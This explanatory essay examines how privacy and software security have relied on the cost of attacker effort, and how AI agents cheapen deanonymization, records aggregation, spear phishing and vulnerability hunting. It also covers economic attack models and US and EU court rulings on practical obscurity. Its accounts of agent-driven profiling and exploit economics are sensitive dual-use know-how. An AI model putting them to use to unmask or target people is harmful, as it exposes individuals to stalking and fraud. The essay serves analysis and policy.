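# Protections that depended on attacker effort, and what happens as AI makes that effort cheap

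## What it means for effort to protect something

Many things are safe only because attacking them would take more skilled time than the result is worth. *Attacker effort* is the skilled human time and money needed to attack one target. For most of the history of computing, this effort was expensive, and people came to rely on that for protection, often without noticing. AI agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can now do much of the same work for a few dollars.

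A woman has posted on a home-brewing forum for eight years without giving her name. In different posts, she has complained about traffic on a particular bridge, mentioned that her hospital had changed its shifts, and said that her sister was getting married in May. An investigator could probably identify her within a few days by reading everything she had written and comparing details like these with staff pages and local newspapers. Nobody has tried, because nobody would gain enough from her name to justify days of work.

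In 2006, the internet company AOL put some 21 million search queries on its research website, with an ID number in place of each user's name. The queries came from 657,426 accounts, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). The New York Times used the searches under one number, which included landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and several people with the same surname, to identify a 62-year-old widow in that town, who confirmed that the searches were hers. Schneier (2006), in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, reprinted the newspaper's remark that this "did not take much investigating". A reporter still had to read one person's queries and think about them, and would have had to start again with a new set to name a second person.

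### Barriers, computation and labour

A barrier, such as a locked door or the check a computer makes before it opens a file, stops an attacker outright. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which security textbooks still draw on, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a system must check every access to every object for authority. As long as the check works, an attacker without permission gains nothing by trying again.

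Anyone can try to guess an encryption key, but there are too many possible keys for any computer to test them all. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a trillion a second would need roughly 10¹⁹ years to try every one. Cheaper labour does not change that number. A better mathematical method might shorten that time, and it would then undo the protection for every user of the cipher at once. This is why a rumour in early December 2026 that AI had broken the cryptography underneath Bitcoin temporarily cut the currency's price by nearly 14%. There was no public evidence for the rumour, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (roughly, "AI can already expose anyone"), a 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The article's main point was that AI could expose the private lives of ordinary people without breaking any cipher.

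The forum poster is protected by the work an investigation would take, which nobody has found worth doing. Anyone can read her posts, and a patient amateur could carry out every step, so no barrier or hard computation stands in the way.

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, gave lawyers terms for these protections. He calls a landowner's fence an explicit structural constraint because somebody designed it to keep people out. A latent structural constraint is a difficulty that follows from the state of technology and happens to keep some conduct from being common. His simplest example is a closed bag. People expect its contents to stay private because nobody can see into it from a distance, so no law against looking has been necessary. Not every latent constraint depends on labour, since no amount of effort would let a passer-by see through the bag. But Surden also includes the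 labour of searching through and combining large amounts of information, which he says society has often relied on to protect anonymity. American law uses the term *practical obscurity* for the privacy that information keeps when each piece is public but finding and combining the pieces takes work.

Surden worried mainly that such protections are hard to see. A threat to a legal right is fairly easy to spot because statutes and court decisions set out what the right is, but no statute records how many hours it takes to read a forum. When a new technology cuts those hours, the protection can disappear quickly, and policymakers may learn they depended on it only after it is gone. He also observed that the required effort prevents harmless and useful conduct as well as harmful conduct. The effort that deters a stalker will also deter somebody looking for a lost cousin.

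Barriers and labour are harder to separate than the examples suggest. A permission check is software, and the people who write it can make mistakes that let an attacker bypass the check. In practice, many barriers hold only until somebody spends enough time to find the flaw.

### Four fields in which labour protects

*Open-source intelligence* (OSINT) is investigation that uses only publicly available sources. The term is unrelated to open-source software. For example, a journalist might work out where a soldier took a photograph by comparing the hills behind him with maps and satellite pictures. All of this material is public, so only the effort of comparing it protects the soldier's position.

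*Deanonymization* means linking a pseudonymous account or an anonymized record to a real person, or to another account of the same person. The home-brewing forum is an example. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) divide the work into two steps. The investigator builds a profile of the unknown author from the posts, then matches the profile to a known identity. Researchers had shown long before that a few facts can be enough to identify a person, but pseudonymous accounts still mostly went unidentified. According to Lermen and colleagues, this was because the attack needed either data already arranged in tables, which an ordinary program could match, or a great deal of work by skilled investigators, who reserved it for valuable targets.

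*Records aggregation* starts with a name and combines separate records about that person into one profile. A land register shows which house a man owns. His running club's newsletter mentions that he trains on Tuesday evenings, and a relative's holiday album shows that he lives alone. Each fact is harmless by itself, but a burglar could combine them to work out when the house is likely to be empty. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that privacy online "has always been protected by cost", because the average person was never worth the expense of an investigation. This protection was incomplete well before AI agents, because *data brokers*, companies that collect and sell personal records from many sources, already profiled consumers by the million. But brokers work best with records in a regular format, which excludes sources like the holiday album.

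Suppose a few hundred dental practices use the same small program to book appointments, and a mistake in it lets one patient open another patient's file. The mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner forbids. A working way to use it is an *exploit*, and a change to the program that removes the flaw is a *patch*. A well-meaning person who finds the flaw will usually tell the program's maintainers in private, so that a patch exists before the public hears about it. This is called *coordinated disclosure*. The flaw may then receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much narrower list, the KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) catalogue, of vulnerabilities that it has confirmed attackers have used.

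A program with no reported vulnerabilities (CVEs) may be secure, or nobody may have examined it. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) take the second possibility seriously for software with few users. Such programs are less well defended than a major operating system and easier to break into, but attackers have mostly left them alone because a few hundred victims would not bring in enough money to justify even a modest search for a flaw.

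Two measures describe how well an investigator identifies people. *Precision* is the share of the identifications that are right. *Recall* is the share of the identifiable people whom the investigator correctly identifies. An investigator who names 300 of 1,000 identifiable forum users, and is right about 270 of them, has a precision of 90% and a recall of 27%. Raising one measure tends to lower the other. If the investigator names people only when very sure, precision rises and recall falls. Both measures matter to the people affected, including those wrongly named, who had nothing to do with the account.

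Precision also depends on how many of the targets can be found at all, as Lermen and colleagues point out about their own attacks. Suppose a method correctly names half of the users who are on its list of candidates, wrongly names somebody for one in twenty of the users who are not, and makes no other mistakes. If 900 of 1,000 users are on the list, the method produces 450 right names and 5 wrong ones, a precision of 99%. If only 100 are on the list, it produces 50 right names and 45 wrong ones, and precision drops to 53%, although recall is still 50%.

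### Work factor and the rule against obscurity

Saltzer and Schroeder added two principles from physical security to their eight design principles for computer security, though they thought the two applied to computers only imperfectly. One was the *work factor*, an early engineering term for attacker effort. The principle is to compare the work needed to get around a protection with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. An attacker who has to type each guess at a terminal, at ten seconds a guess, would need about 53 days of nonstop typing to try them all, so the password may well be good enough. An attacker with a computer that tests a million passwords a second would need less than half a second.

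So the password's strength depended as much on the effort each attempt took as on the password itself, and that strength could be calculated. But as Saltzer and Schroeder saw it, attackers defeat many protections without systematically trying possibilities. They wait for the hardware to fail or search the program for a mistake, and nobody could confidently estimate how long such a search would take.

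Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that most practitioners had come to accept the idea, and that it was the reason for longer passwords and larger encryption keys. Yet Saltzer had left it out when he revised the list of principles with Frans Kaashoek for a 2009 textbook. Smith also noted that different types of effort are often hard to compare. Guessing a key and scanning a network for a weak server are both trial and error, but an hour of one can't be converted into an hour of the other. Engineers could therefore measure the work of guessing, but had no measure for the work of a person who reads, searches and judges. The forum poster and the dental practices depend on that second type of work, and a protection that nobody has measured can weaken considerably before anyone notices.

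Another of the 1975 principles, *open design*, holds that a protection "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" but on something small that its owner can guard and replace, such as a key or a password. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs had published a version of the rule in 1883, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". The practical argument for it is that a design in wide use will not stay secret. Security engineers disparagingly call the opposite practice *security through obscurity*. Smith counted open design among the 1975 principles that were still thriving.

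The rule against relying on obscurity succeeded as a guide for building new mechanisms, but it never accurately described how organizations stayed safe. Venture in Security (2026), a newsletter on the security industry, says the profession condemned obscurity for decades while relying on it. Companies are full of wrongly configured servers and accounts with more access than their holders need, and most of these go unexploited because no attacker has come across them. Attackers, like defenders, have limited people and time. The newsletter offers no figures, and undiscovered flaws are hard to count, but its account agrees with what Carlini and colleagues say about software with few users.

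Hiding something also differs from going unexamined, though the word "obscurity" tends to blur the difference. The rule was meant for people who hide designs, who can instead publish the design and keep only the key secret. The forum poster has hidden nothing except her name, and she has no key to protect her instead.

### What AI agents change

Ordinary software could always repeat a step a million times if a programmer knew the step beforehand. A short script can collect every post on a forum in an afternoon. But ordinary software could not infer from a complaint about a bridge that the author lives in one of two districts, or work out that the hospital's shift system should be looked up next. *Attention* is the part of attacker effort that consists of reading, judging and adapting to one particular target, and until recently only people could supply it.

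Attackers therefore had to choose between what Carlini and colleagues call depth and breadth. They could study one bank for months, or send the same clumsy letter to a million strangers. The average person got the clumsy letter, because a campaign designed around that person's own habits, job and family took too much human time to be common.

An AI agent removes much of the need to choose targets. Given a goal, it picks a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code, reads the result and decides on the next step. It repeats this until it has an answer or gives up. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes OSINT agents this way, as loops in which the model selects the tools for a multi-stage investigation. Once an agent can investigate one forum user, its operator can run it on ten thousand more without hiring anyone.

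An agent can do all of this without being cleverer than a good investigator. Lermen and colleagues say explicitly that a skilled person would also recognize the clues their models use, and that the cost is what has changed. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a post for general readers, Lermen suggests a simple test, which is whether a team of smart investigators could work out who you are from your posts. If they could, an agent probably can too. Daniel Paleka, who worked on both privacy papers, told the news site CyberScoop that security is now "broken" for anyone who relies on nobody ever spending hours or days investigating them.

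Defenders can use AI too, though it helps some of them far more than others. The makers of the dental program can have an agent look for the flaw before anyone else does, and then patch it. The poster could use one to find out how much she has revealed, but she cannot delete the copies other people have already made of her posts.

Venture in Security goes too far when it declares security by obscurity dead because the cost of investigating a target is approaching zero. An agent's time still costs money, someone still has to decide which of its answers to believe, and some facts about a person were never recorded anywhere an agent could search. A target worth less than the new cost to every possible attacker is about as safe as before. Whether the poster is such a target depends on who might want her name, because an angry former husband might pay a great deal for it, while a thief would probably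 pay very little.

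## Economic models of when an attack is worth the effort

A thief who wants only money will compare what an attack brings in with what it costs. Carlini and colleagues put that comparison into a formula, which they adapted from earlier research on ransomware, the software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack

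In a hypothetical example, a small program has 2,000 users, and an attacker who broke into it could make $5 from each, or $10,000 in all. If finding the flaw and building a working exploit takes $40,000 of skilled time, the attacker loses $30,000. If the same work costs $500, the attacker gains $9,500. The program is equally weak in both cases, but the lower cost reduces the number of users needed to break even from 8,000 to 100.

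Rarely used software was seldom worth attacking because much of the effort is fixed, as Carlini and colleagues explain. An attacker has to understand how a program works before finding a flaw in it, and that takes about as long for a program with a thousand users as for one with a million. A program with 10,000 users takes less effort to attack than one with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less. Well-meaning researchers had similar reasons to focus on widely used software. A large company may pay tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for the report of a serious flaw, while a small project rarely has anyone whose job is to read such reports.

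Even a profitable attack might not happen, because someone who can earn $100,000 in a month has no reason to spend the month earning $9,500. The security lab Irregular calls this "attacker scarcity" in *Offense at Scale* (2026). In its example, a software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert break-in because the experts have more valuable targets. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about payments and fraud, described a similar choice in the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*. Lazarus Group, a North Korean military hacking unit, has concentrated on cryptocurrency businesses because its resources are limited. McKenzie thinks it would go after ordinary people's retirement accounts if those were easy to empty. AI agents weaken this protection because attackers can run one on a small target without taking anyone off a larger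 one.

### Many shallow attacks or a few deep ones

Fifteen years earlier, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) had explained why attackers must choose between reaching many targets and putting effort into each one. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, sorted attacks by how their cost changes when the number of targets doubles. The cost of a *scalable* attack, such as spam, hardly changes, while the cost of a *non-scalable* attack doubles because each target takes separate work.

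Herley's example was a spam campaign in which 350 million emails brought in $2,800. Suppose the emails also cost $2,800 to send. For that money, a second attacker who spends an hour on each person at the American minimum wage can reach 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, she must make about 900,000 times as much per person. Better persuasion will not make up the difference. In one experiment Herley cites, personal details raised the success rate of *phishing*, messages that trick people into handing over passwords and the like, from 16% to 72%, only a 4.5-fold increase. She therefore has to pick people who are worth far more than average and whom she can recognize from outside, so everyone else gets only the spam.

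The spammer could not afford to personalize his messages either, because he earned less than a thousandth of a cent from each. Herley calculated that even if personalizing the messages made them 4.5 times as successful, it would be profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each. No person would write a message for that little.

Carlini and colleagues paid up to $15 to have a language model transcribe and assess 680 recorded phone calls from the bankrupt energy company Enron, or about two cents for each two-minute call. If personalizing a message is a task of roughly that size, the model costs over 300 times less than Herley's hour of work, but about a thousand times more than the spammer could spend. Careful attacks on people worth a fraction of a cent would therefore still lose money. The change matters most for people worth more than a few cents to a criminal but less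 than the cost of several hours of skilled work, which probably describes most of the public.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) points out that knowing the name of somebody's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. If each name took an hour of minimum-wage work, the total would be about $7 million. If an agent could find each name for ten cents, the total would fall to $100,000, and the scheme might look worthwhile.

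Herley later made a simpler argument in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014). If the internet had two million criminals, its two billion users would still outnumber them a thousand to one, so most people escape because no criminal has time to target them. The argument assumes that each criminal can target only a few people at a time, but AI agents let one criminal target thousands. Each attack still has to make a profit on average.

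### Why scammers put off most of their readers

Sending an email about a dead prince's fortune costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that can take the scammer weeks. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why the emails are so ridiculous. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria, which many readers already associated with fraud, and another 34% mentioned another West African country. He argued that a scammer loses money on anyone who replies, corresponds for a while and then sees through the story. A ridiculous email puts those people off at the start and leaves the most gullible.

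The reasoning has a simple mathematical form. Let *d* be the share of people who would end up paying, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of working on somebody who never pays. Working on everyone is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred would pay, attacking everyone is profitable only if a success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs. Below that threshold the scammer has to choose whom to work on, and any method of choosing will miss some people who would have paid. Herley imagined a scammer who, shown one person who would pay and one who would not, picks the right one nine times out of ten. If each success earns nine times what a failure costs, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the people who would pay when they make up 10% of the population, but only 34% when they make up 1%. A tenfold drop in possible victims therefore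 reduces actual victims 24-fold. When possible victims are very rare, the same tenfold drop can reduce actual victims a thousandfold.

Herley had no data on which letters earned money. He showed that a ridiculous letter would be a sensible strategy, but not that scammers chose it for that reason. His model does explain how a large group of people could be safe without being careful. They would have believed a good story for a week and then become suspicious, so deceiving them was not worth a scammer's time.

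Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *LLMs and Phishing*, replied that language models would remove this protection because a chatbot can supply the scarce labour of persuading people, which lowers *C* in Herley's formula. To use invented figures, if a success brings in $2,000 and a wasted correspondence costs $20 of somebody's time, answering everyone is profitable only if about one correspondent in a hundred will hand over money. If the cost falls to 20 cents, one in ten thousand is enough. The scammer can then send a believable letter and answer every reply. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, estimated that phishing with AI could earn more than $300 an hour in some scenarios, whereas traditional phishing often loses money.

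### The price of reading

Carlini and colleagues measured the cost of searching a public archive of half a million emails from 150 Enron employees, starting with passwords. An older scanning tool found just over 300, with a precision slightly under 70%, for $1.50. Language models found more than 600, with a precision above 95%, but cost roughly $60 to $100, at least 40 times as much. The researchers calculated that the extra expense paid off if a password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that weeding out the wrong results cost nothing. They warned that the counts would not carry over to modern email, because people in 2002 were more willing to send each other passwords.

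A harder task was to read all of one employee's correspondence and describe the person's relationship with everyone in it. Only one of the models could do this reliably, and running it on the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars, or a few tens of dollars per employee. A person spending ten seconds on each email would need about nine hours per employee. So the model was already cheaper than a human reader, but still too expensive to use on someone chosen at random. Carlini and colleagues thought all their attacks were probably too expensive to make money at the time.

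They expected falling prices to change that. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had at its launch, at less than a hundredth of the price. They cited falls of between 9 and 900 times in the price of a fixed level of performance over the three years to 2025. Another ninefold fall would bring the password search down to about $7 to $11 and the close reading to a few dollars per employee. But the total bill does not always fall with the price per word, because newer agents read and write far more during a task, and some now work for hours.

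### Scarce attention in software

To test their claim about rarely used software, Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 browser extensions, small add-on programs, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. They doubted the search would be profitable, since even companies with millions of users paid only about $500 on average for a report of the same type of flaw.

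Checking the reports probably cost more than running the model. If a specialist charged $100 an hour and needed an hour per report, checking all 54 would have cost $5,400, or 20 times the bill for running the model.

Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, argues in his 2026 essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that software was kept safe partly by good engineering and partly by "a scarcity of elite attention". He estimates that researchers spent 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on work he compares to enormous jigsaw puzzles. At one time the best of them studied the dull subject of how programs store fonts in memory, because it helped them break into web browsers, which were valuable and brought prestige. Hardly anyone took the same trouble over routers, printers or the systems of a regional hospital. A criminal who broke into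 one of those could collect a ransom, but a reliable attack on a browser was worth more, and companies came to treat the neglected equipment as an acceptable risk.

Ptacek adds prestige to the formula. Skilled people chose targets partly to impress their colleagues, so some software may have gone unexamined even where an attack would have been profitable. He expects agents to remove the need to choose between targets. Several veteran researchers he consulted agreed about the direction of the change, although one doubted it would be as easy as he suggested, and another thought agents might not reproduce techniques that nobody has written down.

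A program's number of users is an unreliable guide to how carefully people have checked it for flaws. TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* (2026) describes how Adam Kues, a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber, set four AI agents to work on WordPress, a website program with about half a billion installations. The agents found a way for an anonymous visitor to take over a standard site. Professionals had missed it in twenty years of inspection. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, concludes that people concentrate on the parts of a program where they already expect to find something, which would leave other parts neglected even in famous software.

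### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes the difficulty of getting the money in "profit per victim", where it is easy to overlook. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley argued that this difficulty is often the main limit on online theft. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit *money mules*, who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form that the bank cannot recover. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so a thief with ten mules can empty perhaps 20 accounts, however many passwords the thief has stolen. This limit has weakened since Herley wrote, because criminals can now ask for cryptocurrency or gift cards. McKenzie still counts moving money among the main constraints on scammers, partly because banks force them to reveal either themselves or an accomplice.

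The formula leaves out the risk of arrest. Herley's 2012 paper treats that risk as negligible for internet criminals, though he notes that other researchers' models make it the main limit. The omission matters more when labour is cheap. If a thief sees a one-in-a-hundred chance of a punishment he would pay $500,000 to avoid, the risk adds $5,000 to the cost of an attack. That would hardly matter to somebody already spending $40,000, but it is ten times the cost of a $500 attack. For criminals the police can reach, the fear of arrest may become the largest part of the cost of an attack.

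An attacker who gets past one protection may meet another. In a further test by Carlini and colleagues, a model operating a bank's website filled in the forms for a $500 transfer at a cost of about $3. A real theft would have stopped there, because the bank asks customers for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient. TrustedSec says that AI "changes the economics, not the requirements". A perfectly written phishing message cannot make a hardware security key approve a login on a fake site, and an attacker with no route to an internal server does not gain one by trying harder. Ptacek is less confident about layers, and thinks an agent will treat four defences as the same puzzle repeated four times. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a layer made of complicated software may contain a flaw that an agent can find, while the bank's second confirmation requires something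 the attacker does not have.

Carlini and colleagues deliberately limited their model to attackers who want money, but they list others who act from curiosity, ideology or national interest. For these attackers, getting in may be the whole reward. Herley mentions the journalist Mat Honan, who lost no money when attackers spent several hours taking over his accounts and wiping his devices. Someone with a strong grudge would always have spent those hours. Cheap AI labour adds attackers with weak grudges, who would never have given up a weekend to identify a stranger but might pay $5 to do it during an argument.

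Defenders can use the same AI, and running the model on each browser extension cost only $1.35. But when Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they had confirmed, only one developer answered and issued a patch. Irregular adds that an attacker can concentrate on the weakest point, while a defender has to cover every point. Some defences also relied on the attacker's time being expensive. Herley, for example, had suggested wasting criminals' time with fake bank accounts and other decoys, which does less harm to a criminal whose effort costs a few cents.

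### Four questions about a protection

Together, the formula and its gaps suggest four questions to ask about anything that has stayed safe because attacking it took work.

How much AI lowers the cost of an attack depends on the share of that cost, *s*, that went to skilled reading, judging and adapting. Making that work almost free leaves a cost of about (1 − *s*) times the old one. If that work accounted for $950 of a $1,000 attack, the attack now costs little more than $50. If it accounted for only $200, the attack still costs about $800.

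Whether an attack is worth the effort depends partly on whether the attacker can check success automatically. Ptacek calls vulnerabilities an ideal problem for agents because an exploit either works or fails, so an agent can keep trying without supervision. In Carlini and colleagues' 2025 test, people had to do the checking. Ptacek describes a more recent method in which a model checks its own reports, with a success rate of almost 100%. An attacker trying to identify the person behind an anonymous account has no such test, because a wrong name can look as convincing as the right one.

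Some kinds of exposure are easier to repair or withdraw than others. A bank can replace a password in a minute, but nobody can withdraw a name after a stranger has learned it. Developers can patch software, though Ptacek points out that for some equipment, someone has to drive out and press a button.

Even after AI makes the reading easy, other bottlenecks can stop an attack, such as the need for money mules, a second confirmation step, servers the attacker can't reach, and the risk of arrest.

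The home-brewing poster and the dental booking program from the start make useful test cases, alongside an ordinary bank password.

| | Share of cost that was skilled reading | Automatic check of success | Repair or withdrawal | Remaining bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name behind a forum account | Nearly all | No | No | None, if the attacker wants only the name |
| Flaw in a small booking program | Most | Yes | Yes, if somebody writes a patch and the practices install it | Making money from patients' files |
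| Bank password | Little, since mass phishing already collects them | Yes | Yes | Second confirmation; recruiting mules |

The forum poster does worst on every question except the one about automatic checking. An investigator who cannot be sure of the answer may hesitate to act on it, which gives the poster some protection. But the investigator could still act on a wrong answer and go after the wrong person.

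## Court rulings on scattered public records

Since 1989, courts in the United States and Europe have ruled several times that collecting facts about a person can invade their privacy even if those facts are already public. One reason for these rulings was that collecting such facts used to take so much work.

### Criminal records in a single file

In the late 1970s, a CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists in legal disputes, asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family, whose company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for a federal agency's records, subject to exceptions. The FBI released the files of the Medicos who had died but, according to a history by the Reporters Committee,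 refused to release the record of Charles, the last living brother.

The dispute was over a *rap sheet*, a summary of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. According to FIRE's page on *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee*, the FBI compiled rap sheets on millions of people from information that local, state and federal agencies sent in. Much of this information was already public, but to reproduce Charles Medico's rap sheet, a reporter would have had to find out where he had lived and then ask the courthouse and police in each county for their files.

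The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the FBI. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that there was "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and a computerized summary in one place. He reasoned that nobody would have needed FOIA to get the summary if it had been freely available. He also noted that the FBI kept rap sheets until a person turned 80, long after other people would have forgotten what was in them.

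The Court then weighed this privacy interest against the public's interest in disclosure, which it defined narrowly. FOIA exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and Medico's record would have revealed information about him instead. In an encyclopedia entry on *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, the lawyer David Schulz credits the ruling with bringing the term "practical obscurity" into FOIA law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the department's victory "strikingly broad" because it covered rap sheets in general, not only Medico's.

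But the ruling only allowed an agency to withhold its compilation. The records in the courthouses stayed public, and a private person who visited all of them could still put together the same summary and publish it.

### A debt notice from 1998

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices about forced sales of property to recover social security debts, one of which concerned Mario Costeja González. The newspaper later put its old issues online. According to the Human Rights Guide's summary of *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, he asked the newspaper in 2009 to remove the notice because he had settled the matter years before, but it refused, saying that publication had been legally justified. He then asked Google to remove its links to the notice.

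In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a search engine must in some circumstances remove links from the results for a person's name, even if the page itself is lawful and stays online. The complainant had been named in a newspaper. A bound volume in a library would have done him little harm, because a reader would have had to know which newspaper and date to look up, but anyone could find the page by typing his name into Google. The judges reasoned that a search on a name produces a structured overview of someone's life, which other people could otherwise have pieced together only with great difficulty, if at all. The right to have links removed is weaker for people in public life, because the public may have good reason to find the information.

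The newspaper did not have to delete anything, and a reader who searched for the auction instead of the man could still find the notice. So the remedy restored some of the effort that the search engine had removed, but only for searches that begin with a name. This helps against a curious employer, but much less against an investigator who starts with a forum post and is trying to find the name.

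### Following a car for four weeks

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches. Police usually need a warrant from a judge to do anything that counts as a "search". Watching somebody in a public street traditionally did not count, since any passer-by could do the same.

In 2005 the police attached a GPS tracker to a car driven by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner whom they suspected of dealing drugs, and recorded its movements for 28 days without a valid warrant. An appeals court threw out his conviction. It reasoned that strangers could have seen any one of his journeys, but no stranger would have seen a month of them, and the whole month revealed far more than any single trip. Weekly visits to a clinic, for example, suggest an illness more strongly than one visit does. Under this reasoning, which lawyers call the *mosaic theory*, courts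 should consider the cumulative effect of what the police collect, even if no single piece would count as a search.

The Supreme Court also ruled for Jones, in *US v. Jones* (2012), but Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on the police's physical intrusion on the car. Five of the nine justices, in two separate opinions, objected to the long-term tracking itself. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that following a car for four weeks by traditional methods would have taken "a large team of agents, multiple vehicles, and perhaps aerial assistance", an expense that only an unusually important investigation could have justified. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that cheap tracking avoids one of the ordinary checks on the police, their limited resources.

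Scalia's reply in *United States v. Jones* identified a weakness in this argument. The Court had never treated mere watching as a search, so surveillance by the large team with its cars and aircraft would apparently have been lawful. It seems odd that the police could legally track someone at great expense but not cheaply. Scalia left open whether electronic tracking without a physical intrusion might still be unconstitutional.

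In their 2014 essay *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that following a car covertly cost the police $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker left in place for 28 days cost about 36 cents an hour. Over the 28 days, that is roughly $185,000 versus $240. They proposed a rule of thumb that using a new technique should count as a search if it is at least ten times cheaper than the old one.

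Courts have not adopted that ratio, but the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the cost of surveillance in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Prosecutors investigating a series of robberies at electronics and phone shops had obtained records of which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records gave an average of 101 locations a day over 127 days. Chief Justice John Roberts repeated Alito's observation that long surveillance used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining even seven days of such records was a search. Alito dissented, arguing that the Fourth Amendment protects a person's own papers and that these records belonged to the phone companies.

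### What combining facts adds

Legal scholars have tried to explain why a collection of facts deserves protection that its parts do not have. Daniel Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) calls the combining of facts about a person *aggregation*. A person who gives out one piece of information has some idea of what it reveals, but she cannot easily foresee what it will reveal to somebody who already has twenty other pieces.

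Suppose the home-brewing poster's city has 500,000 people, her hospital employs 4,000 of them, and half of its staff cross the bridge she complained about. If one person in 200 has a sister getting married in May, about ten people fit all three facts. The wedding alone would have left 2,500 candidates, and the hospital alone 4,000.

*The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013), by Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman, lists four conditions that make online information easy to find and understand: a search turns it up, anyone can open it, it identifies the person, and an outsider can tell what it means. The more of these conditions are missing, the more obscure the information is. The poster's messages are searchable and need no password, but they don't give her name, and a stranger would not know which bridge she meant.

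Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2009) focuses on people's expectations about how information is shared, rather than on whether it is "public" or "private". Under her theory, *contextual integrity*, these expectations depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is and on what terms it is shared. A patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist, but not to her employer. Similarly, passing on a fact that hobbyists share on a forum can still violate those expectations.

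The difference between these theories matters once an AI agent can do the searching, because privacy then falls by Hartzog and Stutzman's measure. For Nissenbaum, however, identifying the poster to a hostile stranger is equally wrong whether it takes five minutes or five days. Her theory is therefore the better guide to what the law should still protect when searching takes little effort, though it requires agreement about what people may expect. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which uses contextual integrity to evaluate AI agents, describes three attitudes to the same disclosure. A "privacy fundamentalist" would accept some inconvenience to keep personal details from being passed on, a "pragmatist" asks whether the task needed them, and an "unconcerned" person objects only when something is plainly none of the recipient's business.

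### The case for open records

The reporters who wanted the Medico files were investigating alleged corruption in Congress. A rule that protects scattered facts also protects people who want to hide wrongdoing.

Researchers depend on the same records. In *Using Court Records for Research, Teaching, and Policymaking*, Schlanger and Lieberman (2006) describe the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a collection of documents from civil rights lawsuits. They argue that court files matter because other sources of information about litigation are poor substitutes, and they oppose a plan that might have destroyed many older files.

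Background checks can protect people and their money. The United States has no national database of criminal records that the public can search, so private investigators have to find out where somebody has lived to know where to search. One investigator compiled a prospective business partner's old addresses from online sources, used them to find a criminal record, and persuaded a client to abandon a multimillion-dollar investment. Making those addresses harder to find would have protected the partner at the client's expense.

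Practical obscurity also gives the most protection against people with little money. A large law firm can send staff to twenty courthouses, while a tenant who wants to know about a landlord usually cannot. Schultze (2018), in *The Price of Ignorance*, makes a related argument about the fees that American federal courts charge for electronic records. Schultze begins with a 1978 murder trial in Virginia that the judge closed to the public, which led to a Supreme Court ruling that the public has a constitutional right to attend criminal trials. It was much less clear whether that right extended to court files. Denniston (1994), in *A Gap In Access To Court Documents*, wrote that reporters read these files every day without any constitutional right to see them, and that the Supreme Court had just declined to settle the question.

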